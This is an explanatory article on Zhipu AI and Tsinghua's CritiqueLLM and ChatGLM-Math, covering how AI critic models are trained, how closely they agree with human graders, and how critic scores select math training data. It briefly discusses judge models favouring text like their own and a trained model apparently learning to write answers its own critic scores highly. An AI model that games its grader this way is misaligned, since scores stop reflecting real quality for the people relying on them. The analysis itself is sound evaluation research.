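# CritiqueLLM and ChatGLM-Math: Zhipu AI's research on models that criticise and improve model answers

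## Why Zhipu and Tsinghua trained models to criticise answers

CritiqueLLM and ChatGLM-Math are two research projects that use one language model to assess the answers of another. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Zhipu AI, the company that develops the ChatGLM chatbots, published them in 2023 and 2024. CritiqueLLM is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes an assessment with a score, a task for which researchers then often used OpenAI's GPT-4. ChatGLM-Math used a model of the same kind, specialised in mathematics, to grade a chatbot's attempts at problems, and then trained the chatbot on attempts selected using those grades.

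Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used CritiqueLLM to help train Math-Critique, the mathematical critic in *ChatGLM-Math*. CritiqueLLM and a second scoring model supplied 10,000 graded answers as training examples, all from the top and bottom of the scale, and the researchers used those labels unchanged. People labelled another 5,000 answers from the middle of the range. An answer that CritiqueLLM wrongly scored as excellent could therefore enter Math-Critique's training data without anyone checking it.

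The people overlap as well. Pei Ke and Minlie Huang, the first and last authors of CritiqueLLM, worked in Tsinghua's Conversational AI group (CoAI). Jie Tang and Yuxiao Dong worked in its Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG). Tang, Dong, Xiao Liu and Aohan Zeng co-wrote both papers. Several junior authors were interns at Zhipu, including Xinghan Liu and Yueyan Li on ChatGLM-Math. For CritiqueLLM, the company provided annotators and paid for the computing. It also had a commercial interest in the research, since it used techniques from ChatGLM-Math in its online chatbot.

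### The problem in 2023

By 2023 people were asking chatbots for advice, essays and explanations, where no single wording is right. The best-known older automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, suited such answers badly because they count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. This works tolerably for translation, since good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other. But two good answers on how to prepare for a job interview may share hardly any phrases, and a wrong answer that copies the reference except for an added "not" can score very well.

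Human graders do not have this trouble, but they are slow and expensive. Xu and colleagues add that a company may train its base model further during the weeks of manual annotation, making it stronger. It is then unclear whether the graded answers still resemble what the current model writes.

GPT-4 offered a way around both problems. With suitable instructions, it could read an open-ended answer, explain its strengths and faults, and score it, as often as needed. But a laboratory outside OpenAI had to pay for every answer graded, its access could fail or change without notice, and it risked leaking data to another company. A critic running on the laboratory's own machines would avoid these drawbacks.

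Other groups had already tried to make such critics by training smaller models on assessments that GPT-4 wrote from a direct prompt. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2024) observed in *CritiqueLLM* that these models wrote uninformative critiques, especially when they had no reference answer to compare with, and so could not distinguish between answers of similar quality. CritiqueLLM was an attempt to improve the critiques by training the small model on better examples.

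### Critiques, scores and reference answers

A critique is a written assessment of an answer and a verdict on it, and a critic is a language model trained or prompted to write critiques. In pointwise grading, the critic sees one answer and scores it, here from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Pairwise comparison has two practical drawbacks. Judges comparing two answers tend to favour one because of its position, first or second, regardless of quality. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as models are added. Ranking 17 models by comparing every pair takes 136 verdicts per question, while pointwise grading takes 17. For these reasons, *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for Chinese-language chatbots, uses pointwise grading.

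Either method can include a reference answer, an answer that the researchers consider correct or good and show to the critic as an aid. Grading without one is "reference-free". An invented example shows the difference. A shop cuts the price of a 200-yuan coat by 20 per cent and later raises the new price by 20 per cent. A chatbot, asked what the coat costs now, answers that the two changes cancel out, so the coat costs 200 yuan again.

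A critic with no reference might write that this answer is clear, addresses the question and gives a reason, and award it 8 out of 10. If the same critic also received a reference with the working (200 × 0.8 = 160, and 160 × 1.2 = 192), it would point out that the rise applies to 160 yuan, so the final price is wrong, and lower the score to 2. In a pairwise comparison against a bare "192 yuan", the critic with the reference would choose the bare answer, even though the wrong one includes a fuller explanation.

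A good critic model can grade an answer without a reference by solving the problem itself, but if it can't solve the problem, it may accept a fluent wrong answer. References also have drawbacks, because someone must produce one for every question, and for a poem or a piece of advice the reference is only one of many good answers. CritiqueLLM works with or without a reference, while Math-Critique is always given one.

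### AlignBench

Much of the evidence about these critics rests on AlignBench. Liu and colleagues built it from real queries to Zhipu's ChatGLM service, with some harder problems that researchers added. It holds 683 queries in eight categories:

| Category | Queries | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental language ability | 68 | Classifying text, extracting information, short summaries |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 58 | Chinese culture, characters and history |
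| Open-ended questions | 38 | Advice and recommendations |
| Writing ability | 75 | Practical, professional and creative writing |
| Logical reasoning | 92 | Problems that need several steps of deduction |
| Mathematics | 112 | Elementary to advanced, including proofs |
| Task-oriented role play | 116 | Answering in a part that the user sets |
| Professional knowledge | 124 | Physics, law, music, history and other fields |

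Liu and colleagues wanted the questions to be difficult, so they gave the candidate queries to three chatbots, had GPT-4 score the answers, and threw out the half on which the chatbots did best. Because the questions were difficult, annotators in a first trial found it hard to write reference answers from scratch. GPT-4 therefore drafted the references, and people checked and corrected them.

The benchmark normally uses GPT-4 as its judge. GPT-4 is given the question, the answer and the reference, writes an assessment under several headings, and then gives a score from 1 to 10. The headings depend on the task and include creativity for writing and logical coherence for reasoning. The reference counts as an 8, so a 9 or a 10 means the answer is better than the reference.

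To find out whether such scores match human opinion, the researchers drew 400 queries, taking extra ones from the smaller categories, and collected answers from eight models:

- GPT-4
- three versions of ChatGLM
- Sparkdesk
- Qwen-plus-v1-search
- InternLM-7B-Chat
- Chinese-Llama2-7B-Chat

Human annotators rated each of the resulting 3,200 answers from 1 to 5, using a reference answer for comparison. These ratings are the standard for evaluating automatic judges on AlignBench, including CritiqueLLM.

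The benchmark is useful but has some bias. GPT-4 drafted the references, helped to select the questions and is one of the eight models under test, so a human grader who compares an answer with the reference may slightly favour answers that resemble GPT-4's. Human correction of the drafts reduces this effect but probably does not remove it. Three of the other seven models are versions of ChatGLM, the family on which the researchers also built CritiqueLLM. Liu and colleagues list a judge's preference for text like its own among the known biases of the method.

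AlignBench also shows why Zhipu cared about mathematics. With GPT-4 as judge, the company's chatglm-turbo averaged 7.49 on the six language categories, almost level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 7.59, but scored only 4.74 in mathematics against GPT-4's 7.56. Xu and colleagues argued that the usual training on human preferences would not close this gap, since it rewards text that people like and often overlooks whether the working is right. They cited a 67-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose AlignBench language score rose from 7.11 to 7.60 after preference training while its average on two standard mathematics tests slipped from 58.3 to 57.7. A drop that small in one model is weak evidence. There is stronger evidence that specialising in mathematics can harm language ability, as a mathematics version of the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 gained three points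 on the same tests but fell from 7.68 to 6.53 in language. Zhipu wanted a single chatbot that was good at both, and a critic that could identify incorrect working looked like a way to train one.

Researchers were still using AlignBench in 2025, when *COIG-P*, a paper that introduced a large set of Chinese preference data, made it the main test. The study still used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to judge answers, the task for which Zhipu and Tsinghua had developed CritiqueLLM.

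### Scalable feedback and scalable oversight

Ke and colleagues say that CritiqueLLM's critiques can act as "scalable feedback" for improving the answers of strong models such as ChatGPT. Scalable feedback is feedback that a laboratory can produce in volume, without a person grading each answer. It differs from scalable oversight, an AI safety term for reliable supervision of work that people cannot easily check themselves, such as a very long proof or a large program. A critic can supply plenty of feedback and still fail as oversight if nobody can notice its mistakes.

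CritiqueLLM and ChatGLM-Math both claim to provide scalable feedback. Xu and colleagues go furthest, writing that their method removes the need for manual annotation and for outside models as supervisors. But they also report using 5,000 hand-labelled answers, which they describe as a one-time effort to get the process started. Their claim is about saving human labour and does not extend to supervising work that people cannot judge themselves.

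The AlignBench ratings could not support a claim of that kind either. They measure how closely a critic matches human judgement, which makes sense only where people can judge well. The annotators' trouble in writing reference answers suggests that some AlignBench questions were already near the limit of what people can judge well, and for those questions the graders relied on a reference that a model had drafted.

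### Publication history

CritiqueLLM exists in two versions that differ considerably. The first, a preprint from November 2023, was subtitled *Scaling LLM-as-Critic for Effective and Explainable Evaluation*. It described critics of 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters, trained on data obtained by prompting GPT-4 in the form of a dialogue. The second, subtitled *Towards an Informative Critique Generation Model*, appeared in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok. It replaced the dialogue method with one called Eval-Instruct and covered pairwise comparison as well as pointwise grading. Figures from one version are therefore little guide to the model in the other. Anyone can download CoAI's six-billion-parameter critic, *CritiqueLLM-6B*, under the permissive MIT licence.

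The preprint of *ChatGLM-Math* followed on 3 April 2024, and a conference version came out that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to another large conference on language processing. The method is the same in both, but the account of how Math-Critique was labelled differs slightly. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues credit the labels to CritiqueLLM and an "ORM", probably an outcome reward model, which scores only the final result of an answer. In the conference version, they mention only CritiqueLLM. Both versions cite the November 2023 preprint of CritiqueLLM, and the *ChatGLM-Math* preprint predates the ACL meeting by four months, so the critic that labelled the data was almost certainly the earlier one, from before Eval-Instruct.

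## How CritiqueLLM was built and how closely it agrees with human graders

### The 2023 version

The first version of CritiqueLLM learned to grade answers by imitating GPT-4. Ke and colleagues started from 706 public queries, sorted them into AlignBench's eight categories, and had ChatGPT generate about 260,000 similar ones. After removing queries that were too alike and balancing the rest by difficulty and type, they kept 1,000. Ten chatbots of very different ability answered each query, so that the training data would include poor answers as well as good ones.

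GPT-4 then graded the answers. When the researchers simply asked it for a score, most scores fell close to the minimum or maximum, especially without a reference answer. A critic trained on such scores would learn little about the middle of the scale. Giving GPT-4 detailed criteria spread the scores out, but only when it also had a reference answer to compare with.

They solved this with a two-turn dialogue. In the first turn, GPT-4 graded the answer against the reference. In the second, it rewrote its critique to remove every mention of the reference and could change the score by at most one point. The second critique reads as though GPT-4 had judged the answer unaided. This gave the small model better examples of reference-free grading than GPT-4 produced when it had no reference. It may also have taught the model to deliver confident verdicts on problems it could not solve.

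Ke and colleagues trained ChatGLM2 models of 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters on 8,865 samples. They trained separate critics for grading with and without references, because mixing the two kinds of data made both kinds of grading worse. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped the smaller critics much, since the 6-billion-parameter critic stopped improving after about 60 per cent of the samples and the 12-billion one after about 80 per cent. The researchers suspected that data quality had become the limit.

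### Eval-Instruct

The 2024 version used a newer base model, ChatGLM3-6B, and a new way of producing the training data. The critic now had to handle four settings: pointwise grading and pairwise comparison, each with and without a reference. Eval-Instruct has GPT-4 write critiques for one setting and derives the other three from them:

1. GPT-4 answers each question, and people check its answers, which then serve as references.
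2. GPT-4 grades the chatbots' answers one at a time against these references.
3. One rewriting prompt turns the pointwise critiques of two answers into a pairwise comparison. Another removes the reference from a critique.
4. The researchers apply the two prompts in both orders. Comparing first gives a pairwise critique with a reference, then one without. Removing the reference first gives a reference-free pointwise critique, then a reference-free comparison.
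5. Both routes therefore end in a reference-free comparison of the same two answers. Where the two verdicts contradict each other, the researchers drop the pair. This removed 7.7 per cent of the data.

The prompt for step 3 gives GPT-4 the question, both answers and the critique of each. GPT-4 must compare the answers heading by heading, covering every important detail in the critiques without mentioning the scores. If the scores are far apart, the verdict should normally follow them unless one of the critiques contains an obvious mistake. If they are close, GPT-4 may decide against them but must explain why. In the coat example, the comparison would have to point out that the first answer applies the price rise to the wrong amount, rather than cite its score of 2.

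The check in step 5 catches errors introduced by rewriting on one route. It is much less likely to catch a mistake in the original pointwise critiques, because both routes start from them. The 7.7 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-4 graded wrongly.

This time the researchers trained a single model on all four settings, using 12,102 and 12,095 samples for the two pointwise settings and 6,190 and 5,428 for the two pairwise ones.

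### Agreement with people

Ke and colleagues compared the critics' pointwise scores with AlignBench's human ratings in two ways. For the text-level correlation, they correlated the critic's scores for the eight models' answers to each question with the human scores, then averaged the results over all questions. For the system-level correlation, they averaged each model's scores over the whole test, then correlated the eight averages with the eight human averages. The figures below are Pearson correlations, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

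| Version and grader | Text-level, with reference | Text-level, without | System-level, with reference | System-level, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: ChatGLM2-6B, not trained as a critic | 0.194 | 0.178 | 0.705 | 0.577 |
| 2023: CritiqueLLM, 6 billion | 0.434 | 0.240 | 0.936 | 0.797 |
| 2023: CritiqueLLM, 12 billion | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.950 | 0.909 |
| 2023: CritiqueLLM, 66 billion | 0.591 | 0.428 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
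| 2023: GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.503 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| 2024: CritiqueLLM, 6 billion | 0.555 | 0.366 | 0.995 | 0.954 |
| 2024: GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.523 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

In the 2023 experiments, training more than doubled ChatGLM2-6B's text-level correlation with human scores when it was given reference answers, and larger critics did better in every column of the results table. The 2024 critic has 6 billion parameters but scored higher than the previous year's 12-billion-parameter critic. Eval-Instruct probably accounts for some of the improvement, though the base model and the amount of data had also changed.

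At system level with references, the 2024 CritiqueLLM model agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4 did. On single answers, it came fairly close to GPT-4 with a reference (0.555 against 0.629) but fell well behind without one (0.366 against 0.523). Removing the reference lowered GPT-4's agreement too, but it lowered CritiqueLLM's more, as one would expect if the smaller model can solve fewer of the problems itself.

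In the 2023 results, the 66-billion-parameter critic, working without reference answers, slightly outperformed GPT-4 on open-ended questions and writing, and by a wider margin on Chinese language and culture (0.486 against 0.416). It was weaker on tasks with definite answers, such as mathematics, which Ke and colleagues attributed to ChatGLM being less capable than GPT-4.

Reference answers are still useful to much newer judges. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, a judge given reference answers agreed with human labels on 92.67 per cent of 300 answers. That task was simpler because the only labels were "correct" and "incorrect".

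The researchers also asked annotators to compare explanations by different critics, looking first at whether they were correct. The 66-billion-parameter critic's explanations were about as good as GPT-4's and clearly better than those of the two smaller critics. With references, all three sizes had system-level correlations above 0.93, so a critic can evidently rank chatbots well while giving poorer reasons for its scores.

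### Why averages look better than single verdicts

The two kinds of correlation can differ greatly. Ke and colleagues tried Baichuan2-13B-Chat, a general chatbot, as a judge without further training. When it was given reference answers, its text-level correlation was only 0.165, but its system-level correlation was 0.875.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that people give every answer by model A a 6 and every answer by model B a 5. A critic is always wrong by two points, too high as often as too low:

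| Question | Critic's score for A | Critic's score for B | Critic prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | B |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Average | 6 | 5 | A |

The critic misjudged all eight answers and picked the wrong one on question 3, but both averages are exactly right.

If the critic graded eight models on 250 questions, as in the 2023 test, and the models' human scores ran from 3 to 6.5 in half-point steps, its errors would largely cancel. Each model's average would be off by roughly 0.13 points (2 divided by the square root of 250). That would seldom change the ranking, and the system-level correlation would be about 0.99. The text-level correlation would be only about 0.5, because on any single question the critic would have a one in four chance of reversing the order of any two models, even the best and the worst.

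*Judging the Judges* (2024), which studied model judges on questions where people largely agree, found that a judge can tell models apart without agreeing closely with people. A company choosing the better of two chatbots can therefore use a fairly unreliable critic if it tests them on enough questions.

If a developer uses a critic to choose training examples, as Zhipu did in mathematics, the model learns to imitate the answers the critic accepts. The candidates often come from a single model, so the critic's ability to rank models doesn't help. Random mistakes need not ruin the training, because the accepted answers will still be better on average than the rejected ones. Consistent mistakes in one direction are more dangerous, and *Judging the Judges* found that models used as judges tended to approve an answer when in doubt, small models more so than large ones.

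High correlations can hide other faults too. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model judges, of which 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test, which compared their pattern of agreement with that of human annotators.

### Self-preference

Averaging also does not remove a bias towards one model. Ke and colleagues checked for this bias in 2023 by comparing each grader's average scores for GPT-4 and for ChatGLM, the model family they built CritiqueLLM on. The ChatGLM figure is an average over the three versions in AlignBench.

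| Grader | GPT-4's answers | ChatGLM's answers | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.552 | 4.781 | 1.77 |
| CritiqueLLM, 6 billion | 6.936 | 6.096 | 0.84 |
| CritiqueLLM, 12 billion | 7.100 | 6.012 | 1.09 |
| CritiqueLLM, 66 billion | 7.276 | 5.739 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4 | 7.834 | 5.696 | 2.14 |

Every automatic grader gave both models higher scores than people did, so the gap between the models is more informative than the scores. Human graders put GPT-4 1.77 points ahead. Its lead was less than half as large with the 6-billion-parameter critic, 1.54 points with the 66-billion-parameter critic, and 2.14 points when GPT-4 itself was the grader. Ke and colleagues concluded that CritiqueLLM and GPT-4 both favour text from their own base model, and that this bias weakens as the critic gets larger.

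Weak judgement is another possible explanation for the small critics' results. A critic that often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will give them similar scores, which shrinks the better model's lead, and here the better model was ChatGLM's rival. A larger critic makes fewer such mistakes, so the lead would recover with size even if the critic had no bias towards ChatGLM. Weak judgement does not so easily explain why GPT-4's scores widened its own lead, although the size of that effect is uncertain. AlignBench's annotators used a five-point scale, but the human average for GPT-4 here is above 5, so the researchers had presumably converted the ratings.

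*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, dealt with this difficulty better by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank a panel of other models gives that same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the panel did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than one per cent of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about eight per cent of the bias, so the judges seem to favour the kind of text they write, whether or not the names are shown.

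In 2023 Ke and colleagues left self-preference to future research, and in the 2024 version of their paper they suggested using several critics. This should help if the critics' biases differ, but models from one family may share them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied how Qwen-based judges that handle both images and text scored one another. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a different Qwen-based model, the judge showed a preference for that model. A panel of ChatGLM critics would be a poor safeguard for the same reason, and critics from different families may still share a bias if they all learned from GPT-4's critiques.

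### Independent tests

Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Praetor*, used CritiqueLLM-6B as a baseline for their own 7-billion-parameter critic. They showed the critics each pair of answers in both orders and counted agreement only when both of a critic's verdicts matched the label. The table gives the percentage agreement on three of their six pairwise tests and the average over all six.

| Critic | AlignBench pairs | AUTO-J, Chinese | JudgeBench | Average of six tests |
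|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritiqueLLM-6B | 58.3 | 50.8 | 13.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not trained as a critic | 66.9 | 42.5 | 25.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.6 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 65.1 |
| Praetor-7B | 77.7 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 65.7 |

On average CritiqueLLM did slightly worse than a newer general model of about the same size that had no training as a critic. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 supplied the labels for the AlignBench pairs, so the first column measures agreement with those models, not people. On AUTO-J, which covers everyday uses of chatbots and where people chose the better answers, CritiqueLLM was level with GPT-4o mini and Praetor. Its verdict stayed the same 78.8 per cent of the time when the order of the answers changed, the highest rate of any critic in the comparison. On LLMEval, a Chinese test with scores from crowdworkers, its pointwise scores correlated with the human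 ones at 0.58, against 0.69 for GPT-4o mini and 0.66 for Praetor. This is a respectable record on ordinary Chinese questions for a small model from the previous year.

On JudgeBench, a set of difficult English problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, CritiqueLLM agreed with the labels on only 13.6 per cent of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give about 25 per cent under the same rule. CritiqueLLM also lost seven points when Leng and colleagues translated the AUTO-J questions into English, so the language explains part of the low JudgeBench score, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

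CritiqueLLM also adapted poorly to a different scoring scale. When Leng and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 3, it often gave scores above 3, and its scores were off by 3.05 points on average, more than the width of the scale. They attributed this to its training, which had used only a ten-point scale.

Other critics trained on GPT-4's critiques also had mixed results. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared critics' scores for single answers with human scores, using a rank correlation multiplied by 100. GPT-4-turbo reached 63.5 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, a general chatbot, reached 32.8. Three much smaller critics trained on GPT-4's critiques reached 36.1 (Auto-J), 21.5 (UltraCM) and 17.9 (TigerScore). Lan and colleagues took the results as proof that such training data is effective, but only Auto-J's result clearly supports this.

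Their results varied by task, which matters more for what Zhipu did next. Across all the models they tested, the average correlation was 27.3 on language tasks and 18.5 on mathematics and coding, where the written critiques were also worse. Across all tasks, the most common faults were overlooked errors and missing or poor suggestions for correcting them. How well a model judges one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) reached the same conclusion after finding that agreement between models and people varied widely across 20 datasets. It recommended checking a model's judgments against human ones on the particular task before using it as a judge.

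## What happened when a critic chose the training data for ChatGLM-Math

Xu and colleagues trained a separate critic for mathematics and tested it on mathematical answers. They then used its scores to choose training answers for a 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM model.

### Math-Critique

Math-Critique reads a question, a reference answer and a model's answer. It writes a short assessment that points out any mistakes, then gives a score from 1 to 10. Its instructions put the final result first and the working second:

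| Score | Final result | Working |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Wrong | Goes wrong near the start |
| 3–5 | Wrong | Starts well, goes wrong later |
| 6–8 | Right | Contains some faulty steps |
| 9–10 | Right | Right throughout |

Xu and colleagues trained the critic from the ChatGLM3-32B base model on about 15,000 graded answers from various versions of ChatGLM and other models. CritiqueLLM had labelled 10,000 of these and human annotators had labelled the other 5,000, though an appendix gives the numbers as 8,800 and 6,500. The annotators, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, also rewrote the critiques to fit the scoring rules.

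Math-Critique correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong 90.5 per cent of the time on a further 800 answers that people had marked. GPT-4 did so 90.2 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 62.1 per cent. Math-Critique was correct on only two or three more answers than GPT-4, so the two were about equally accurate.

The published examples show one advantage of Math-Critique over a simple check of the final result. In a linear algebra problem, the reference solution used *k* for an arbitrary constant and the model's answer used *p*. Math-Critique correctly treated the solutions as equivalent and gave the answer a 9.

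In another example, Math-Critique did less well than Xu and colleagues suggest. Claude-2 had to find *y* in the equation 4*x* − 3*y* = 12 for four values of *x*, and got three of them wrong. Math-Critique gave the answer a reasonable score of 3, but its critique mentioned only two of the three mistakes. The omission did not harm the training, which used the scores and not the written critiques.

### Rejective fine-tuning

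The first training stage was rejective fine-tuning (RFT). In the usual version, described in *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program discards those whose final answer differs from the known correct answer, and the researchers train on the rest. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, kept solutions that reached the right answer by different calculations, so that the model would learn more than one way to solve a problem.

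Xu and colleagues used Math-Critique's score in place of the matching program:

1. They grouped similar questions and drew evenly from the groups, to avoid repetition.
2. The model answered each question several times, and Math-Critique scored every answer.
3. They kept correct answers, but only for questions that the model had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes not.
4. They trained the base model on these answers together with general instruction data.

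Written as a formula, the rule accepts an answer if its score is above a bound, generally 0.7, and the average score of all answers to that question is below 1. Neither number makes sense on a scale of 1 to 10, so the researchers must have rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, probably by dividing by ten. An answer would then need at least an 8, so some answers with a faulty step could get through. The formula is also looser than step 3, because scores of 9, 10 and 10 average less than 1 after rescaling even though all three answers are correct.

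One training problem asks how far apart the starting points of the first two lanes should be in a 400-metre race, given that each lane is 1.25 metres wide. The second lane's semicircular bends are 2.5 metres wider in diameter than the first lane's, so the second lane is longer by π × 2.5 metres. The reference answer is 7.85 metres, using 3.14 for π. One of the model's answers used 3.1416 and gave 7.854 metres. Math-Critique accepted this answer, and it went into the RFT data.

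A program that required an exact match would have rejected this answer, and so would the rule Xu and colleagues used to mark some of their tests, which allowed a difference of only one millionth. But a tolerance of 0.1 per cent would have accepted it, so this problem hardly needs a critic. There is a stronger case for using a critic when the result is an expression, as in the linear algebra example.

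With Math-Critique's accuracy at 90.5 per cent, the share of wrong answers in the training data also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose that Math-Critique is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers. If 60 of 100 sampled answers are right, it accepts about 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones. If the questions are harder and only 20 are right, it accepts about 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

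### Direct preference optimization

RFT trains the model only on good answers, while the second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), also uses bad ones. Xu and colleagues sampled new answers from the model after RFT, concentrating on questions it had got wrong earlier. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, they paired the answers that Math-Critique scored highest and lowest.

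In the race problem, the rejected answer gave the distance as 2.5 metres, which is the difference between the two diameters without the multiplication by π. Math-Critique gave this answer a 1 and the accepted answers a 9 and a 10.

For each pair, training reduces a quantity called the loss, which has two parts:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(c) / π₀(c)] − β log [π(r) / π₀(r)] )

Cross-entropy loss = −log π(c)

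Total loss = λ × DPO loss + cross-entropy loss

Here π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers, and π₀ stands for the same probabilities before DPO began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities, and λ is the weight of the DPO part.

The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. With β set to 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 if the model doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. It falls by the same amount if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, so the model can reduce this loss while becoming less likely to write the good answer. The cross-entropy part counteracts this, because it falls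 only when the chosen answer becomes more likely.

Xu and colleagues added the cross-entropy loss because training with the DPO loss alone was unstable. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found the same combination useful with Llama-2-70B-Chat. After one round of training, their model solved 73.1 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 61.8 per cent with the DPO loss alone. Without the cross-entropy loss, the chosen answers became less likely during training.

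### Results

Xu and colleagues tested the model before training, after RFT and after both stages. The last column gives results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for comparison.

| Test | Before | After RFT | After RFT and DPO | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems, per cent) | 29.0 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K (school word problems, per cent) | 75.8 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 91.4 |
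| MathUserEval (1 to 10) | 3.25 | 4.01 | 4.23 | 4.14 |
| Hungarian school-leaving exam (points) | 39 | 58 | 73 | 68 |
| AlignBench, language (1 to 10) | 7.37 | 7.42 | 7.80 | 7.59 |

These were strong scores for a model of this size in early 2024, but not by a year later. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) listed seven maths models with only 7 billion parameters each that scored between 74 and 83 per cent on a 500-problem version of MATH.

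Xu and colleagues built the MathUserEval test because the standard test sets did not resemble what users ask. It has 545 questions, 342 elementary and 203 advanced. Some come from university exams, and the rest come from simulated conversations in which annotators asked a chatbot mathematical questions based on their daily experience. Annotators also wrote the reference answers, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the models. The researchers describe the test as outside the domain of the training data, but this is doubtful because simulated conversations also supplied about 37,700 of the 116,800 items for RFT. The untrained model's starting score is also uncertain. An appendix lists it as 3.39 instead of 3.25, which would reduce the total gain from 0.98 to 0.84.

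The model improved in mathematics without the loss of language ability seen in the mathematics version of InternLM2. On AlignBench, writing improved most, from 7.37 to 8.41, while Chinese understanding fell slightly, from 7.02 to 6.90. Scores on MT-Bench, an English conversation test, barely changed.

The reason language ability improved is less clear. Nearly all of the gain came in the DPO stage. One experiment below used general preference pairs in that stage, which could explain the gain if the final model was also trained on them. However, Xu and colleagues say elsewhere that all the data they added were mathematical. The safer conclusion is that the training did not damage language ability, perhaps partly because the first stage included general instruction data.

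### How much did the critic contribute?

Xu and colleagues had removed all instruction data about solving mathematical problems from the model's earlier training. This made the effect of the new data easier to see, but it also left the model unusually weak at mathematics, so almost any good mathematical training data might have produced a large gain.

The ablations, experiments that leave out part of the method, give some idea of how large the effect was. All the models in this table started from the same 32-billion-parameter base, and Math-Critique graded the MathUserEval answers.

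| Training | MathUserEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath, a public English dataset | 2.80 | 77.9 | 35.6 |
| RFT without real-life or academic questions | 3.29 | 74.8 | 27.6 |
| Full RFT | 3.74 | 82.4 | 39.5 |
| Full RFT, then DPO on general pairs | 4.14 | 81.5 | 37.8 |
| Full RFT, then DPO with mathematical pairs | 4.37 | 82.6 | 41.0 |

Training on public data alone raised the model's MATH score from 29.0 to 35.6, well over half of the gain to the 39.5 it reached with RFT. The choice of questions mattered, since without the real-life and academic ones (second row) the GSM8K and MATH scores were no better than before training. Neither result isolates the critic's effect, because Xu and colleagues did not train this model on the same questions with answers selected another way.

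Math-Critique is also a questionable grader for a model trained on Math-Critique's preferences. The DPO stage raised the model's MathUserEval score by 0.63, from 3.74 to 4.37, when Math-Critique graded the answers, but by only 0.22 when GPT-4 Turbo did. The model may have learned to write answers that Math-Critique in particular scores highly. DPO on general pairs also raised the Math-Critique score by 0.40, even though it lowered the scores on GSM8K and MATH. Some of the gain under Math-Critique therefore probably came from better presentation.

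The DPO stage's most impressive result was a rise from 58 to 73 on the Hungarian exam, which human markers graded. But the exam has only 33 questions, worth 117 points by the researchers' count, so 15 points is about four questions' worth. On the much larger GSM8K and MATH sets, DPO added 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, in three ways. This experiment, reported in an appendix, is the closest they come to a control without the critic. The figures are percentages, and the average covers five academic tests, three of them Chinese.

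| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Ape210k (Chinese) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.6 | 33.6 | 73.6 | 64.5 |
| Ordinary RFT | 79.2 | 35.2 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| STaR | 83.7 | 40.3 | 72.8 | 66.0 |
| Method with Math-Critique | 84.2 | 43.7 | 84.2 | 75.3 |

The comparison with ordinary RFT is unfair because that model trained only on the English questions from GSM8K and MATH. STaR is a better comparison because it used the full collection of questions and the same amount of data. In STaR, the model sees the reference answer as a hint and writes a solution that leads to it. This worked almost as well as the critic on GSM8K, but far worse on the Chinese tests. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of their Chinese reference answers were too poor to serve as hints. But STaR changes both how the model writes solutions and how the researchers select them, so the difference in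 scores does not measure the value of the critic alone.

Tu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2025, though with different models. They sampled eight answers to each problem in the MATH training set and built DPO pairs in several ways. The simplest method randomly picked one answer with the right result and one with a wrong result. The others used reward models, which score answers or individual steps. The figures are averages over four mathematical tests.

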